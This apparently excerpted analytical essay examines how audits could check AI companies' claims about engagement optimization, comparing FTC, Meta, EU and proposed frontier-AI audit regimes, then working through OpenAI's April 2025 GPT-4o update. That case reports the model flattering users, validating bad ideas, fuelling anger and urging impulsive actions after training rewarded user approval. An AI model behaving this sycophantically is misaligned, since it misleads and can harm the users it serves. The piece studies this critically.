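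The order called for an "assessment", which is easier to pass than most people would expect an audit to be. As the lawyer Megan Gray explained in *Understanding and Improving Privacy "Audits" under FTC Orders* (2018), an assessor could start from management's description of the company's controls and report whether the company followed it. If the description left out a serious risk, such as what app developers did with data after they received it, the company could still pass.

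In 2019 the FTC fined Facebook $5 billion and changed the rules for its privacy assessor. The agency gained the power to approve and remove the assessor, who now had to gather and test evidence independently and could not rely primarily on management's assertions. The new order also banned Facebook from misleading the assessor. In 2023 the FTC reported that the new assessor had found gaps and weaknesses in the company's privacy programme. It is reasonable to guess that the new rules led to the change in findings, but they may not have, because a different firm was examining a different programme.

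An auditor who took PwC's approach to a claim about optimization would start with a memo in which OpenAI describes how it launches new versions of ChatGPT. If the auditor checked only whether staff followed the memo, they would miss a usage dashboard that the memo did not mention.

### The reviewer of Meta's housing ads

The reviewer in Meta's 2022 settlement with the US Department of Justice had a much more precise question to answer. The department had accused Meta of using discriminatory algorithms to decide who saw housing ads. Meta agreed to build a system that makes the people who see an ad more closely match the people eligible to see it, by sex and estimated race. If women make up half of the eligible audience but get 58% of the views, the gap is 8 percentage points, which is within the settlement's limit of 10. By the end of 2023, Meta had to meet that limit for 91.7% of the housing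 ads covered by the target when measured by sex, and for 81% when measured by estimated race or ethnicity.

The consultancy Guidehouse, which both sides accepted, had to verify that the system met these targets. A reviewer can do this without interpreting anyone's motives, and Meta can't pass by producing a well-written policy. The weakness is the measure chosen. *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (Imana, Shen and colleagues, 2025) points out that the settlement counted views instead of people, and allowed Meta to narrow a gap by showing an ad less. If 600 women and 400 men would have seen an ad, Meta could equalize the numbers by showing it to 400 of each, which would help no men. In the paper's tests with real ads, the system reduced the gaps but made it more expensive for advertisers to reach each person.

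A numerical promise about chatbots would need the same scrutiny before anyone hired an auditor. A company could meet a cap on minutes per session, for instance, by splitting one long conversation into several short ones.

### Auditors hired by the platforms in Europe

Under Article 37 of the Digital Services Act, the largest platforms and search engines must commission an audit of their compliance every year. They choose and pay the auditor. The Act tries to limit the conflict of interest by banning fees that depend on the result, restricting what other services the auditor can sell to the platform, and preventing a firm from auditing the same platform for more than ten years running. For each obligation, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. The platform must respond to the auditor's recommendations within a month and eventually publish the report,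 although it can remove confidential information.

Before the Act became law, Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2021) warned in *Taming the Few* that auditors who depend on a handful of very large clients could become reluctant to criticize them. The first audit reports came out in late 2024, and large accounting and consulting firms, which could also win other business from technology companies, did much of the work. The detailed audit rules also require the platform to tell its auditor which benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. The auditor can reject these benchmarks, but has to start with the client's view of good compliance.

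Publication is the strongest part of the European model. A researcher who doubts an auditor's method can read at least an edited account of it, whereas Meta's American auditor will send the full findings to the states. OpenAI will have to commission a European audit for ChatGPT's search function. If regulators decide that the same duties cover chat, the auditor could ask whether the company studied how its launches affect dependence, but the audit would still not include checking a sentence in a blog post about ads.

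### Assurance levels for AI companies

In *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), Miles Brundage, who once led policy research at OpenAI, and his colleagues propose a more ambitious arrangement for AI. Outside experts would verify leading AI developers' safety and security claims, using secure access to non-public information. They define four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit justifies. Level 1 is a time-limited audit of particular systems with fairly restricted access, close to the best existing outside evaluations. At higher levels, auditors see more of the organization and rely less on what it tells them. Level 4 involves continuous checks designed to work even if the company is trying to deceive the auditor, and would suit an international treaty. Brundage and his colleagues recommend level 1 as a baseline and level 2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies.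 They think the top two levels need further research.

Two audits could both report "no evidence of optimization for time spent" and deserve very different amounts of trust, depending on their level. At the lowest level, an auditor might read a sample of launch reviews that the company selected and report that none listed longer use as a benefit. This would be decent evidence if the company were honest but prone to mistakes. At a higher level, the auditor would draw the sample from the traffic logs and interview the staff involved. To catch a company that kept its real targets in private chats, the auditor would need something close to level 4.

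The proposal lists social effects such as addiction to AI among the risks that auditors should cover, along with misuse, unintended behaviour and information security. Under the proposal, they would also examine how a company makes decisions, as well as its models. An auditor with that remit would have good reason to ask for retention goals and A/B test results.

Current arrangements are narrower. OpenAI's pilot of embedded assessments covers alignment, safeguards and monitoring, but not launch decisions. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models calls for developers to arrange outside evaluations of severe risks, and specifies four: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of control; and harmful manipulation. Harmful manipulation is the closest of these to engagement, but an evaluator can test whether a model is able to manipulate people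 without seeing the company's launch reviews. An AI company could therefore truthfully say that it had undergone extensive outside testing even if nobody outside had checked its claim about time spent.

### A mandate for checking a claim

Closing that gap would require a contract that states the claim and which interpretation of it the auditor will test. At OpenAI, the auditor could test whether anyone counted longer use in favour of a ChatGPT launch after January 16, 2026. Anthropic would first have to explain what it means by Claude's "only incentive", or agree to a narrower question, such as whether return visits count in favour of a Claude launch.

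The states suing OpenAI could require such an audit in a settlement and choose the auditor themselves. Without a lawsuit, a company could let an outside body pick the auditor from a list of qualified firms, and could pay several years' fees in advance so that it couldn't end the work after one bad report. The auditor would need the access that Meta has granted and a remit that explicitly covers team goals, experiments, launch decisions and reward signals.

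The public report could be short, giving the number of launches sampled, the number in which staff treated longer use as a benefit, and one of three verdicts: the records contradict the claim, the records support it, or the auditor could not tell. The third verdict keeps the auditor from having to guess when the company refuses to hand over records or no longer has them. If the records contradict the claim, the company should have to correct it publicly within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days, and the auditor should be free to send the evidence to the FTC if the company doesn't.

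## A worked case: ChatGPT's April 2025 update

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. It began withdrawing the update three days later because the model had become too sycophantic. When one user asked, as a joke, whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT answered that it "has potential". OpenAI acknowledged that, besides flattering users, the model had fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

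Outsiders probably know more about this launch than about any other in ChatGPT's history. OpenAI has admitted some of the facts, employees (mostly unnamed) have told reporters others, and the rest is inference.

### What training rewarded

OpenAI's first explanation, published on April 29 in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, was that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In a fuller account three days later, OpenAI wrote that the new thumbs-up and thumbs-down reward, changes to memory and fresher data may each have played a part. Each had looked beneficial on its own, but the company believed that together they had weakened the primary reward signal.

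A company can weaken a signal in this way without changing its weight. Suppose the primary signal has a weight of 0.8 out of a total of 1.0, and engineers add a feedback signal with a weight of 0.4. The primary signal's share of the total then falls from 80% to 57%.

OpenAI was already using thumbs ratings from users to train its models before the update, according to the April 29 post. Schechner, Jin and Hagey (2025) later described a broader shift in the Wall Street Journal article *Sam Altman's sprint to correct OpenAI's direction and fend off Google*. They reported that OpenAI had moved towards one-click feedback from users and away from professionals' evaluations of answers. People involved in the training told the Journal that staff called the method LUPO, short for "local user preference optimization". ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and engineers trained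 GPT-4o on a distillation of their choices.

According to the Journal, early versions trained heavily this way did not improve much on internal tests of science or reasoning. But users loved the model, so engineers kept relying on the method in later updates. Some staff had warned that overusing it could make the model unsafe. One person who had worked on the model said it produced a "'wow' bump" on dashboards that tracked daily active users. The remark was about GPT-4o in general, not the April update.

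By OpenAI's account, user approval was therefore an optimization target in training. Nobody has reported that training also rewarded minutes of use or return visits. The "wow" bump suggests that rewarding approval raised daily use anyway, and that staff knew this.

### Why version HH won

The best account of the launch decision is Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. It reports that engineers created many candidate versions and narrowed them to a handful with the highest scores for intelligence and safety, which OpenAI then A/B tested. One version, which staff came to call HH, stood out. Four employees said that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

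Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, then tried HH and thought it felt off, according to one of its members. It did too much to keep conversations going and praised the user too readily. OpenAI released it anyway, and has admitted doing so because of "the positive signals from the users who tried out the model", despite some expert testers' doubts.

The two accounts differ on what those doubts were. OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing and that some testers were more concerned about tone and style. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never became part of the formal test results, or if it began later than the article implies. But if the channel's messages predate the launch, OpenAI's wording was too favorable to the company.

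The evidence doesn't establish whether OpenAI chose HH for its return rate. Users both liked HH more and returned to it more, so the two metrics agreed. The testers' assessment conflicted with both, and OpenAI followed the metrics. Return rate may have decided the launch, or user preference may already have settled it. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told the Times that in early 2023 OpenAI had begun tracking how often people used the product, which was "controversial at the time". The reporters write that by April 2025 daily and weekly return had become an important measure, so it would be surprising if return rate played no part in the decision.

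### The usage goals that came later

In October 2025, Turley declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all staff. Four employees with access to the company's Slack told the Times that he described "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and wrote that the new, safer version of ChatGPT wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year.

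Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, went further on December 1 and declared a "code red". Schechner and colleagues report that his memo told staff to pause side projects such as the Sora video generator for eight weeks and to improve ChatGPT through "better use of user signals". They write that he believed OpenAI had dealt with the worst effects of training on such feedback and could now benefit from it. His other priorities were ordinary improvements to ChatGPT's personalization, speed, reliability and the range of questions it would answer. He also postponed OpenAI's advertising plans. In public, Turley said the team was focused on growing ChatGPT and making it feel "more intuitive and personal", according to Search Engine Land's *OpenAI hits pause on ChatGPT ads as CEO declares a ‘code red’*.

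OpenAI also had a target of a billion weekly users by the end of 2025 and missed it, according to Wall Street Journal reporting relayed in Bloomberg's *OpenAI Misses Its Own User and Sales Goals, WSJ Reports* (2026).

These memos came six months or more after HH, so they are poor evidence of why OpenAI launched it. They are much better evidence of what the company wanted from ChatGPT between its public statements in August 2025 and January 2026.

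| Place | Fact | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs ratings | Admitted |
| Training | The update weakened the signal that limited sycophancy | Admitted, as the company's belief |
| Training | Engineers relied on side-by-side preferences despite warnings | Unnamed insiders |
| Training | No reward measured minutes or return visits | Inferred, because nobody has reported one |
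| Launch | OpenAI put users' reactions ahead of testers' doubts | Admitted |
| Launch | People came back to HH daily more often | Four unnamed employees |
| Launch | Return rate helped HH win | Inferred |
| Goals | OpenAI has tracked frequency of use since early 2023 | Named insider (Turley) |
| Goals | Staff had a goal of 5% more daily users | Four unnamed employees |
| Goals | Altman asked for "better use of user signals" | Press reports of his memo |

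### The rollback and the promises

OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt late on Sunday, April 27, to limit the damage, and the next day began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI described the restored model, GG, as more balanced. But the Times reports that GG dated from late March and was also sycophantic, and Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI kept GG because it did not want to lose gains in maths, science and coding.

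The company also promised to change how it trains and releases models. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) concluded that outsiders could not tell whether it had done so, because the company had published no technical details of its fixes. Later releases partly show whether it did.

OpenAI promised to make sycophancy testing part of its launch process, and soon published results. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored answers for sycophancy and used the score as a reward signal in training GPT-5. On a fixed set of test messages, the score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, sycophantic answers became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users. These are OpenAI's own measurements, but the outside audit by Kirgis and colleagues also found much less bad behaviour in ChatGPT-5 than in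 ChatGPT-4o.

It is harder to tell whether OpenAI still runs such tests before every launch. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the safety report on an August 2026 update to ChatGPT's default models, has sections on mental health and emotional reliance but none on sycophancy. Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* quotes an OpenAI research lead's May 2026 announcement that a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant improved on sycophancy, so OpenAI seems to have kept measuring it.

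OpenAI's most important promise was to block a launch over problems with a model's behaviour "even when metrics like A/B testing look good". It faced a similar decision with the August 2026 update. In simulated conversations about self-harm, which OpenAI had made deliberately difficult, 9.9% of GPT-5.6 Sol's answers broke the company's policies, compared with 3.3% for the previous default model, a statistically significant difference. OpenAI launched the model, saying that it had seen no increase in undesirable answers in its online experiments and would investigate the discrepancy afterwards.

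As in April 2025, OpenAI had a warning from one kind of test and reassurance from live users. But this time it used the live experiments to look for bad answers directly, rather than relying on whether people liked the model. The promise mentioned hallucination, deception, reliability and personality, but did not clearly cover self-harm tests. I would not call this a broken promise, though a cautious company might have investigated first.

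OpenAI appears to have kept its promise to announce small changes. In February 2026 it announced an update to GPT-5.2 Instant that Altman described as "Not a huge change", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI says ChatGPT update improves response style and quality*.

**Using feedback differently.** On April 29, OpenAI wrote that it would "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". By August, it said it had "changed how we use feedback", but it did not describe the change. According to the GPT-5 system card, users' preferences still helped train the router, the software that decides which model answers a question. Altman's December request for "better use of user signals" could mean measuring satisfaction over months, as OpenAI had promised, or going back to one-click approval. The Journal's reporters took it to mean the latter.

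### Do the facts contradict OpenAI's statements?

None of this evidence contradicts OpenAI's denials about time spent. OpenAI openly said in its August 2025 post that it paid attention to return visits. Its 5% goal was for daily active users, not time spent, and it could have reached that goal entirely by attracting new people. The company made its categorical denial only in January 2026, after every event described here except the later updates.

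OpenAI's conduct also supports it to some extent. The company withdrew HH, which had done well in its A/B test, and in August it replaced GPT-4o with a less flattering model that some users found cold. A company that cared only about return visits would have been slower to do either, although public ridicule of HH gave OpenAI a commercial reason to act.

The case against OpenAI concerns the impression its August post gave. The post begins, "Our goal isn't to hold your attention". Few readers would have expected a company-wide push for more daily use two months later, prompted partly by a worry that the safer model wasn't connecting with people. Setting a goal to raise a metric also goes much further than paying attention to it.

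The post's use of return rate as a sign of usefulness has a bigger problem. If the four employees are right, OpenAI had seen a clear counterexample that spring, when people came back more often to a version the company soon judged harmful. The post mentions the bad update, but not its higher return rate. A short A/B test might have measured only the novelty of being flattered, which might have faded. Even so, OpenAI had good reason by then to doubt the measure it was recommending to the public.

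Two days after the January denial, OpenAI's finance chief reported record numbers of daily and weekly users in *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (Friar, 2026). She wrote that as AI systems move "from novelty to habit, usage becomes deeper and more persistent", which strengthens the company's economics. She was writing mainly about agents that work in the background, which people can use heavily without watching a screen. Still, a company that profits from habitual use has to give stronger evidence that it isn't trying to encourage the habit.

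On balance, this evidence does not refute the January sentence, because it has little bearing on what the sentence claims. The August post was, as far as outsiders can tell, literally accurate about time spent, but it was misleading about how much OpenAI wanted people to come back.

### Combining the evidence with odds

These judgements can be made more explicit with a little arithmetic. The likelihood ratio of a piece of evidence is the probability of seeing it if a hypothesis is true, divided by the probability of seeing it if the hypothesis is false. To combine several pieces, multiply the starting odds by each ratio:

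final odds = starting odds × L₁ × L₂ × L₃

One hypothesis is that in 2025, users returning more often counted in favour of launching a version of ChatGPT. Another is that users spending longer on it counted in favour. An observer who thinks each hypothesis is as likely to be true as false starts with odds of 1 to 1 on each. All the ratios here are invented.

| Evidence | Return counted | Longer use counted |
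|---|---|---|
| Employees' accounts of the HH test and launch | 4 | 1.3 |
| Employees' accounts of the 5% goal | 5 | 1.5 |
| OpenAI's August denial about time spent | 1 | 0.9 |
| Final odds | 20 to 1 | 1.8 to 1 |
| Probability | 95% | 64% |

The same evidence nearly settles the first question but leaves the second open, because a company that pushes for daily users is only somewhat more likely to count minutes of use as well.

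OpenAI's denial barely changes the probability that it pursued time spent, because it would probably have published the denial either way. Suppose 90% of companies that ignored time spent would deny pursuing it, and so would 80% of companies that pursued it. The likelihood ratio is then 0.8/0.9, or about 0.9, so the denial alone lowers a 50% probability that the company pursued time spent to 47%. If companies had to make the denial under oath, perhaps only 20% of those pursuing time spent would risk it. The ratio would then be 0.22, and the probability would fall from 50% to 18%.

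The formula works only if the pieces of evidence are independent of each other once the hypothesis is fixed. Four employees described the Code Orange message, but because they were all describing the same message, their agreement shows only that it probably exists and that the Times quoted it correctly. Multiplying by 5 for each employee, which gives 625, would therefore overstate the evidence. If reading the message itself would justify a ratio of 6, then reports from people who have read it can't justify more than 6, however many there are.

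The first two rows of the table may overlap too. The Times attributes both the HH result and the Code Orange message to four employees, but doesn't specify whether they were the same four. If we cut the first ratio from 4 to 2 as a precaution, the probability that return counted is still 91%.

Retellings should get a ratio of 1. The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarizes the Times investigation and reports that HH became the favourite "because users returned more frequently". It leaves out that users also preferred HH's answers, which makes the evidence about users returning look stronger than it was. Zoë Hitzig's resignation essay should also get a ratio of 1.

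The code red memo has somewhat better support. The Information and the Journal both reported on it, and Bloomberg's *OpenAI CEO Urges ‘Code Red’ ChatGPT Push as Rivals Move In* (2025) cites its own unnamed sources. These reports make it very likely that Altman sent the memo, but they don't clarify what he meant by "user signals".

### The records that would settle the rest

| Remaining question | Record that would settle it |
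|---|---|
| How much did user approval influence HH's training? | Reward weights and scales for GG and HH, and the answers that would have ranked first without the feedback signal |
| Did return rate decide the launch? | A/B results for every candidate, and the launch review |
| Did "usage patterns" include minutes of use? | The test's metric definitions |
| Did staff warn about sycophancy before the launch? | Dated messages from Model Behavior's Slack channel |
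| Did the 5% goal affect individual launches? | Team goals, bonus criteria and launch reviews from late 2025 |
| What did "better use of user signals" change? | Reward specifications from before and after December 2025 |
| Can a bad sycophancy result still block a launch? | Test results and pass marks for each 2026 update, including any that OpenAI held back |
| Has OpenAI kept its January promise? | All launch reviews since January 16, 2026 |

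State attorneys general are in the best position to get these, through their June 2026 subpoena. OpenAI received it four days after filing confidentially to go public, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). If the offering goes ahead, OpenAI will also have to publish a registration statement, as Anthropic has.

An investigator who could get only one of these records should ask for the A/B results for every candidate that competed with HH. If users liked another version just as much but came back to it less often, and its other results were similar, OpenAI's choice of HH would be hard to explain unless return rate had influenced it.
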